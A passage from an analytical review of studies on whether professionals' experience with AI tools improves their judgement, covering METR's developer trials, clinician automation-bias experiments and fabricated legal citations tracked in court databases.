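METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

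These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR called the data "very weak evidence" about the size of the gain, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. A developer who wrongly felt faster in early 2025 may therefore have been right a year later because the tools had improved, even without becoming a better judge of them.

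An individual's sense of speed also leaves out the extra work created for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A solicitor who drafts twice as quickly may likewise not notice that her supervising partner now spends longer correcting her work.

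In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that people with more experience of AI tools reported larger increases in the value of their work. Practice may not be the reason, as with Anthropic's similar finding about experienced users, and these people may also have been more overconfident. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

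METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. They may instead have lowered them too far, or had work that benefited less from AI.

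## Clinicians: expertise, training and learning from AI errors

The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well, and some had practised with AI for many hours, but they got no feedback during the trial showing that AI was slowing them down, so it is hard to tell which kind of experience failed to help them. Research on doctors comes closer to separating these kinds of experience, because researchers can plant an error in an AI's advice and see who follows it. A doctor might reject the bad advice because she knows the disease, because a course taught her how AI fails, or because she has seen the same tool make mistakes with earlier patients.

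### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had taken such a course. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 participants. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

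Three other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, marked the reasoning. They looked at the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The preprint gives these results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
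| **Right diagnosis ranked first** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures average all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on the case that contained it. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% when the advice was sound. They still got most of those cases right, though some may never have looked at the advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

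The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to AI errors. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points to the same errors, which would mean the training worked, or they might have lost the same 14. Other trials also lacked an untrained group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 doctors, all with AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of warnings and confidence signals, enrolled 72 doctors, who had all been trained too.

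The Pakistani trial also had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap is between doctors who received good advice and doctors who received bad advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 80%, the errors lowered scores by about 7 points, and good advice accounts for the rest of the gap. The good advice may have helped only a little. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. If good advice helped the Pakistani doctors as little, the errors caused most of the 14-point gap.

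### The same advice from a colleague

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A mistaken note from a respected consultant may mislead a doctor in the same way, and nobody would call that automation bias.

A further control group could settle whether it matters that the errors came from AI. These doctors would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe they came from a consultant. If they did just as badly, the errors would be harmful, but no more so for coming from AI. Adding untrained doctors to both groups would also test the course. If the course works by teaching doctors about AI, trained doctors should resist errors attributed to AI better than untrained doctors do, but should resist errors attributed to the consultant no better.

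Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run part of this comparison in *Do as AI say*. They asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each accompanied by advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants thought it came from an AI system and others from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received wrong advice in two cases.

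Wrong advice made both groups of doctors much less accurate, and its supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they still relied on it, which is another example of stated trust not matching reliance.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least about labels. Humans prepared the advice, so the experiment could not test whether a language model's fluent reasoning is more persuasive than a colleague's. But for the same reason, the technology's age matters little.

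The objection affects what a course should teach, though AI errors are just as dangerous to patients either way. If doctors defer to advice in general, teaching them to reach their own diagnosis before reading anyone else's may help more than a lecture on hallucinations. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, whereas a decision aid can show them its answer before they have done so.

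### Sixty patients and a meaningless label

The doctors in these experiments had little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors that chance in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, probably the most direct test of whether clinicians learn from experience that an AI is wrong. Their results cover 223 working doctors, recruited through an online survey platform, with about 12 years' experience on average.

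The doctors imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a drug still in development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug, meaning more likely to improve with it, and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctors saw the disease and the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

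The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating for both types was 50, the difference between the two rates. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug does nothing |
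|---|---|---|
| **"Highly sensitive" patients treated** | 89% | 78% |
| **"Low sensitivity" patients treated** | 56% | 37% |
| **Rating for "highly sensitive" patients** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Rating for "low sensitivity" patients** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Correct rating for both** | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and came to believe that the drug worked better for the "highly sensitive" patients. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug was moderately effective. After 60 patients in the first experiment, doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

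The first experiment is weaker evidence of a failure to learn than it looks. The average doctor gave the drug to about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 with "low sensitivity". Recovery rates in samples that small can differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance, so a doctor who began with some trust in the AI had no strong reason to abandon it. The average doctor also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug. About 13 "low sensitivity" patients went untreated, which made a comparison possible, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

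The doctors' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the average doctor treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. If the drug does nothing, recovery rates in groups of that size will rarely differ by more than about 24 points, yet the ratings averaged over 55. The doctors may have counted the recoveries among patients they treated and paid little attention to the untreated patients. In both experiments, their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

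Vinas and colleagues suggest a related explanation, in which a label encourages doctors to give the drug, most patients who get it recover, and the doctors credit the drug. This resembles the loop between trust and checking, since the AI's error influences which evidence the user collects about it. In the second experiment, doctors who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also tended to think it more effective for them (correlation 0.57). But the correlation could also arise because doctors who already believed in the drug gave it more often.

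The task left out most of what doctors normally use, including histories and test results, and the disease was invented, so the experiments show what feedback does when domain expertise can't help. The researchers didn't say whether the AI had been validated, and they think most participants assumed it had. No group received labels from a human source, but in the team's earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the instructions did not explicitly attribute to AI. This again fits the view that any authoritative source can mislead.

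The engineering students in Berlin, by contrast, became more careful after a single failure, which they could trace to one bad diagnosis. In the drug experiments, no single patient's outcome could prove the AI wrong, because some "highly sensitive" patients would fail to recover even if the labels were accurate. A doctor could discover the error only by counting recoveries across patients.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a similar failure in a real tool, a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored only 0.63 for discrimination in an independent test. Routine use had not revealed the decline in its calibration. Feedback therefore seems to teach doctors much more about errors they can trace to a particular patient than about errors that show up only when many cases are counted together.

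### Trusting advice too little and too much

Even doctors who know how accurate an AI tool is may not give its results the right weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to estimate the chance that each of six fictional patients had a urinary tract infection. The researchers then showed the doctors a positive or negative test result and asked for a new estimate. They told some doctors that the result came from a urine dipstick, a standard quick test, and others that it came from a clinically approved AI tool that used the patient's records.

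Both tests had a stated sensitivity of 80% (the share of infected patients who test positive) and a stated specificity of 60% (the share of uninfected patients who test negative). With either test, a doctor who thinks an infection is 50% likely should raise her estimate to 67% after a positive result. A negative result should change her estimate more, lowering it to 25%.

The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. After an AI result, the change was 7.6 points (41%) smaller. About a third of the doctors who saw AI results barely responded to most of them, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. Doctors who did use the AI treated its negative results as no more informative than its positive ones, a mistake they didn't make with the dipstick. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after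 a negative dipstick.

In another set of cases, doctors saw both results together. Some knew that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or no information. These doctors still changed their estimates almost as much as those who thought the two results were independent, in effect counting the dipstick twice.

In practice, it can be sensible to be cautious about a new AI tool, because the developer's accuracy figures may not hold in a particular clinic. But doctors in the study were asked to assume that the tool was approved, and were given the same accuracy figures for both tests. The effect was also nearly the same among doctors who had previously thought the dipstick was less accurate than those figures.

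The doctors' knowledge of the dipstick is the best evidence here for the correction hypothesis. Before they saw any figures, they estimated its sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, close to published estimates of 81% and 58%. They also knew how to interpret its results. Doctors can therefore have a good idea of how often a familiar tool fails, though Huang and colleagues could not separate what the doctors had learned by using it from what they had learned in training. A dipstick is also simpler to learn about than a chatbot, because it does one job, doesn't change with software updates, and can later be checked against a laboratory culture.

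Medical students in China made the opposite mistake. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 of them 15 cases, each with five drugs to choose from. The students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Half the students also saw an explanation of the advice.

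Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 3.3 points. The researchers also calculated how accurate the advice would have to be to justify the change in students' beliefs. With explanations, this implied accuracy was 88% for right advice and 79% for wrong advice, so students overrated the AI even when its advice was wrong. Explanations may not account for all of this, because the researchers estimate elsewhere that they raised implied accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that students also overrated right advice without them.

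Explanations reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, even if it stated its uncertainty. They reduced accuracy by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points when it only named a drug.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different people with different kinds of advice. The Danish doctors saw only a positive or negative result from an unfamiliar tool, in a field where they see patients regularly. The students saw several sentences of medical reasoning about exam questions. They had averaged 62% on similar questions without help, so they had good reason to defer to a tool that got 73% right. These studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from the doctors' expertise and how much from the form of the advice.

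### What seniority changes

Breast imaging provides the clearest evidence that domain expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 fictional patients, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Ten residents were early in their training. The other ten were in its last two years and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The percentages show how often they recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy:

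| | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Early residents, all cases** | 77% | 45% |
| **Advanced residents, all cases** | 91% | 89% |
| **Early residents, cancer cases** | 92% | 48% |
| **Advanced residents, cancer cases** | 88% | 96% |

Advanced residents were also much better than early residents at discriminating between right and wrong AI estimates. Their median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when the AI was right and 1 when it was wrong, while early residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3.

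However, the errors in this task were fairly easy to detect. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the images instead of interpreting the images themselves. Anyone who understood the described findings could see that a wrong estimate didn't match them. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each group had only ten residents.

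Experience protects doctors less against AI errors when they have to find the evidence in an image. In the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, very experienced radiologists still misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the AI suggested a wrong category. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that they classified 45.5% correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists.

The difference was smaller in the chest X-ray experiment, where 28% of radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Two cases per person is a crude test, and some doctors would have missed the diagnosis without any advice. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall, but nothing Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

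Seniority also affects how much doctors gain from AI. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, recruited 28 doctors at a large Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels from recent residents to consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases without help, then again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The two groups without specialist experience started well behind the haematologists but improved significantly after seeing the suggestions, and the differences between the levels were then no longer significant. The haematologists, who had started high, did not improve significantly. Reading the model's reasoning added no significant benefit for the doctors as a whole.

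When the correct diagnosis was missing from the model's list, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as when the list included it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The measure also groups doctors who failed to improve because the list didn't help with any who dropped a correct diagnosis because of it, and only the latter were misled. The study is therefore better evidence that good suggestions help junior doctors than that bad ones harm them.

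A Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, had similar results. With AI, junior residents detected 61.6% of cancers instead of 56.9%, and senior residents 64.1% instead of 55.4%. Consultants' increase, from 68.5% to 70.5%, was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that consultants gain less, because the confidence interval for their improvement extended to 6.4 points, more than the junior residents' gain of 4.7. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, could not reliably compare junior and senior readers, because only one study reported how much AI improved senior readers' sensitivity and the studies defined "junior" differently.

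*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of individual differences, measured how 140 radiologists performed on chest X-rays with and without AI. Some became more accurate with it and others less. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous experience with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. The last of these is the only direct measure of hands-on familiarity in these studies of seniority. The AI's accuracy mattered more, because wrong predictions made radiologists' results worse.

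This is evidence that having used AI tools does not by itself make a doctor better at working with one. But the researchers recorded only whether radiologists had used AI, so a few trials of a product counted the same as years of daily use. They also measured the overall benefit of AI, which depends on both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. If experienced users were better at rejecting bad advice but less willing to accept good advice, the two effects could cancel out.

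Radiologists' skill without AI was no better at predicting how much they improved with it. When the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. The pattern disappeared when they used separate cases for each, because it had come from regression to the mean. Studies that group doctors by rank instead of by score, like the one in haematology, avoid this error.

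### Which cases expertise protects

These studies suggest that domain expertise protects doctors from incorrect advice when they can recognise the error from the patient's evidence. The advanced residents had the relevant findings in writing and had recently trained in that specialty. A radiologist who sees a clear mass on a scan doesn't need to know anything about AI to reject a report that the scan is normal.

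Expertise helps much less when the evidence is hard to see. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss disease. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found that emergency medicine specialists' results on subtle cases of collapsed lung improved by 42.6 points with AI help. These specialists had evidently been missing many such cases on their own, so they would often be least able to notice the AI's misses in the cases where they most need its help.

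People who know more can also lose more when AI advice is wrong. Among the Chinese students, those who were competent and suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from explanations when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Bad advice can sway a student who was leaning towards the right drug, but does little harm to one who would have chosen the wrong drug anyway. This result comes from one subgroup of students, so it may not apply to specialists, who have better reasons to stick to their first answer.

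Regular use of AI may also weaken the expertise that doctors need to catch its errors. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a study of doctors who routinely used AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it after its use became routine. The study only compared the two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. If the AI was the cause, the doctors lost some of the skill they needed to notice what it missed as they became more familiar with it.

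## Lawyers: fabricated citations and the decline of checking

A legal citation is much easier to check than a colonoscopy. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case is in the law reports. If a doctor misses a growth during a colonoscopy, it may never come to light, and specialists may disagree about whether it was visible.

Lawyers also have a clear duty to check. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has told the lawyers it regulates in England and Wales that they remain accountable for their work whether or not they used AI (Local Government Lawyer, *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals but concerns remain*). Some of their failures to check become public, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against them and judges write about the fake citations they find.

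The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

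Looking up a case shows only that it exists. Checking whether it supports the argument takes much longer and leaves more room for judgement.

### A database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but others involve false quotations from real cases or wrong accounts of what those cases decided.

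The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded it on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the US. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A separate UK tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

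US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were 361 in 2026 by mid-October. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" (Fifth Circuit, 2026). It may have started to abate soon afterwards. The database has 462 cases worldwide from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

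The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of the cases listed on 23 November came from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries were therefore older decisions, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise further.

### Why the count is not an error rate

An AI error enters the database only after several things happen. Someone uses AI for a court filing, the AI invents something, and the person misses it. Then somebody else catches it, and the court writes about it. A change in how often any of these things happens changes the number of entries.

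The number of filings exposed for citing fake cases can rise tenfold even as filings prepared with AI become half as likely to cite one. Suppose people use AI for 10,000 filings in one year, 2% of them cite a fake case, and courts expose a tenth of those, or 20 filings. The next year people use AI for 100,000 filings, 1% cite a fake case, and courts expose a fifth of those, or 200 filings.

Use has grown. In a Law360 Pulse survey cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts are also more alert. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Because Charlotin only began collecting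 cases in 2025, he may also have missed more early cases than later ones.

The recent fall in the count is just as hard to interpret. It could reflect better tools, more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer think a fake case is worth mentioning.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. Known incidents are therefore rare among lawsuits, but the rate is a poor measure of how often AI invents cases, because most of those lawsuits may not have involved AI, and nobody knows how many contain fakes that no one caught.

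Scientific publishing has a better estimate of how common fabricated citations are because researchers searched for them instead of relying on complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of a random sample of court filings would give the legal profession an estimate of its own rate, and automatic citation checkers like those discussed in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) could make such an audit affordable.

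Even that rate would combine the tool's errors with people's failure to catch them. It would not include the two invented cases the solicitor caught, because she removed them before anyone else saw them. She therefore knows of errors that no audit of filings could find, but she has so far avoided the consequences of not checking, which the database records.

Charlotin has evidence from both his own use of AI and the cases he has collected. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin has had to work around hallucinations when using AI, but thinks the gain in efficiency is worth it. After collecting more than 2,000 cases, he told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered".

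### Which lawyers appear

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, examined 114 US cases in the database that involved lawyers, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, half were solo practices, another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault acted for the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and for the defendant in 31%.

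Solo and small practices make up much of the US legal profession, so they could account for many of the fabricated citations even if their lawyers are no worse at using AI. To compare firms fairly, one would need to know how many court filings each kind of firm writes with AI. Large firms may also have more people to catch a fake citation before it reaches the court, so their lawyers could be just as careless individually.

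The figures on tools have the same limitation. Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in 6 and Lexis's in 3. In Vaquill AI's later count, about half of the 117 lawyer entries that named a tool mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead simply because more lawyers use it.

Neither count records how much experience the lawyers had with AI. Pfefferkorn found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. This suggests that inexperience was part of the problem, although lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to plead ignorance. A better test would compare these lawyers with similar lawyers whose AI-assisted briefs contained no fake citations, to see which group had used AI longer.

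At least one of the lawyers could not plausibly have been new to the subject. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had its own AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. He filed quotations that did not appear in the real cases he cited. When he learned of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. His case shows that training and responsibility for AI do not always prevent such mistakes.

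A lawyer can also use a tool and still misunderstand what it does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes another case, in which a lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed that her legal AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Neither was true, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings. Citations look the same on the screen whether or not a tool has checked them, so she could have used the platform every day without discovering her mistake.

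### Verification drift

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, coined the term "verification drift" for a gradual loss of caution. A user starts out wary of AI output, grows confident in it because the prose is polished and authoritative, and comes to feel less need to check it. This resembles the loop between trust and checking described earlier, except that the writing style can cause the drift even before the user has seen a run of apparently good answers.

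The idea comes from Alimardani's *Borderline disaster* (2025), a study of an elective course on law and emerging technologies. Students had to write a policy submission to government on self-driving vehicles, according to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*. They could use AI if they supported its content with credible sources and reflected on how they had used it. Before starting, they practised writing prompts and verifying output, and received feedback. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let Alimardani study their assignments.

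In an article for LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, Alimardani reports that completely invented sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not say. One wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the source, this figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. A reader who checked only that the source existed would not have caught the error.

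Alimardani at first missed several of these errors. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. He had domain expertise and good reason to be suspicious, but he still needed far more time than ordinary marking allows.

The study is good evidence that instruction and practice do not guarantee careful checking, but much weaker evidence of drift. Alimardani examined finished assignments, so he couldn't tell whether a student had checked carefully at first and then stopped, or had never checked much. He offers drift only as one possible explanation. The study also had no untrained group, so, as in the Pakistani trial with doctors, the training could have prevented many errors without preventing all of them. To measure drift, researchers would have to record which sources each person opens over weeks or months. The Berlin experiments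 recorded this for about two hours and found no significant decline.

A simpler explanation for missing checks is that they take too long. One academic has argued that the time lawyers spend verifying AI output cancels out the time it saves. In a reply published on Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner objects that this "paradox" does not rest on new empirical evidence. The argument may hold for some tasks and not others. A solicitor who asks a chatbot to shorten her own letter can check the result in two minutes. But if she asks it to summarise ten judgments she hasn't read, proper checking means reading all ten, and she may skip some even if she trusts the chatbot no more than she did on her first day using it.

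### More use and more worry

Surveys by LexisNexis suggest that lawyers have become more worried about AI errors as they have used AI more, the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity made them complacent. Dimitrov (2026) reports that 83% of the 543 UK legal professionals in its latest survey were worried about inaccurate or invented AI output, up from 57% at the start of 2024. Meanwhile, the share using AI for legal work rose from 11% in 2023 to 61% in 2025 and 94% in 2026, and 34% now use it daily. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026), the report on the survey, concludes that regular use "has done little to ease concerns about inaccurate outputs".

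LexisNexis has a commercial interest in this finding, because lawyers' worry about ordinary chatbots helps to sell its own AI tools, which draw on its library of legal sources. The survey also found that 81% of lawyers felt more comfortable with AI grounded in such sources. The company's interest doesn't make these figures wrong.

Using AI also may not have caused the rise in worry. Between the two surveys, courts sanctioned or publicly criticised lawyers over hundreds of filings, so a lawyer who had never used a chatbot could have become more worried by reading the news. Comparing daily and occasional users in the same year would give better evidence, though people who worry less may choose to use AI more.

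It is unclear whether the extra worry has made lawyers' risk judgements more accurate. If Charlotin is right that the tools have improved, lawyers became more worried while each answer became less likely to contain a fabrication. But they may have been too relaxed in 2024. They may also have good reason to worry more now because they use AI for more of their work, including legal research, where 69% of those surveyed use it.

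Worry is an attitude, like trust, and lawyers who worry about relying on AI may still rely on it without checking its output. In the same survey, 52% of lawyers worried about becoming too reliant on AI, and one in ten said they depended on it to do their jobs.

Lawyers can also worry about a tool while feeling confident in their own use of it. In LexisNexis' *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026), which covers more than 1,000 legal professionals, 90% felt confident using AI, up from 75% in 2023–24, but 39% named inaccurate or invented output as their biggest concern. A lawyer could give both answers if she thinks that AI often makes mistakes but that she will always spot them. If she is wrong about always spotting them, her worry won't protect her clients.

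### Legal reasoning after using AI

To spot those mistakes, a lawyer needs to understand the law in question, and AI could weaken that understanding if she lets it do her reading. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested this in a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four tasks:

1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo setting out the rule they established. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
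2. All students answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. All had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new set of facts, again without AI.
4. All had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini.

Students who used AI in the first task did better in the third, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse because they would have absorbed less. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains that these students had written better first memos, and that their later advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of those memos. He concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule, and that they kept this understanding when they no longer had the tool.

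The students used AI under favourable conditions. They had only five sources, and the researchers told them to read these, check Gemini's account against them and ask follow-up questions. If students carry a good AI summary into later work, they would presumably carry over a bad one too. The researchers did not plant errors in the summaries, so the trial could not test this.

In the revision task, students who had written weak memos improved them with AI, but those who had written strong memos tended to make them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that they were tired and short of time, and accepted changes that made their wording less precise. If so, they relied too much on AI even though they had written the memos themselves and knew what they had meant. But no group revised without AI, so fatigue alone might explain some of the decline. Regression to the mean might also contribute, because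 the graders had probably marked some of the top memos too generously the first time.

The trial shows that using AI carefully once need not damage the understanding a lawyer needs to judge its answers. It did not measure whether students could recognise a wrong answer, or whether they would still read the sources after using AI many times. Schwarcz considers the effect of long-term use on lawyers' skills the biggest risk, and says there are still no data on it.

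### Tools sold as reliable

Companies that sell legal research tools have offered lawyers a way to avoid much of this checking. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. Some companies said this method eliminated or avoided hallucinations. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of the company's Westlaw tools.

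In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims by putting more than 200 preregistered legal questions to three legal tools and GPT-4, then checking the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, answering 65% of the questions correctly. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

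Connecting an AI tool to a real legal database doesn't prevent such errors, because the tool can find the wrong document or misdescribe the right one. Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. A search may also return a passage that closely matches the question but comes from another jurisdiction.

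Magesh and colleagues measured these rates before their paper was accepted in March 2025. The tools have changed since, and their current rates may be much lower. The researchers also chose questions that would help identify weaknesses, so the rates could have been lower in everyday use even then. No newer public test of the same three products seems to have replaced this one, and the UNC Law Library was still quoting its figures in June 2026.

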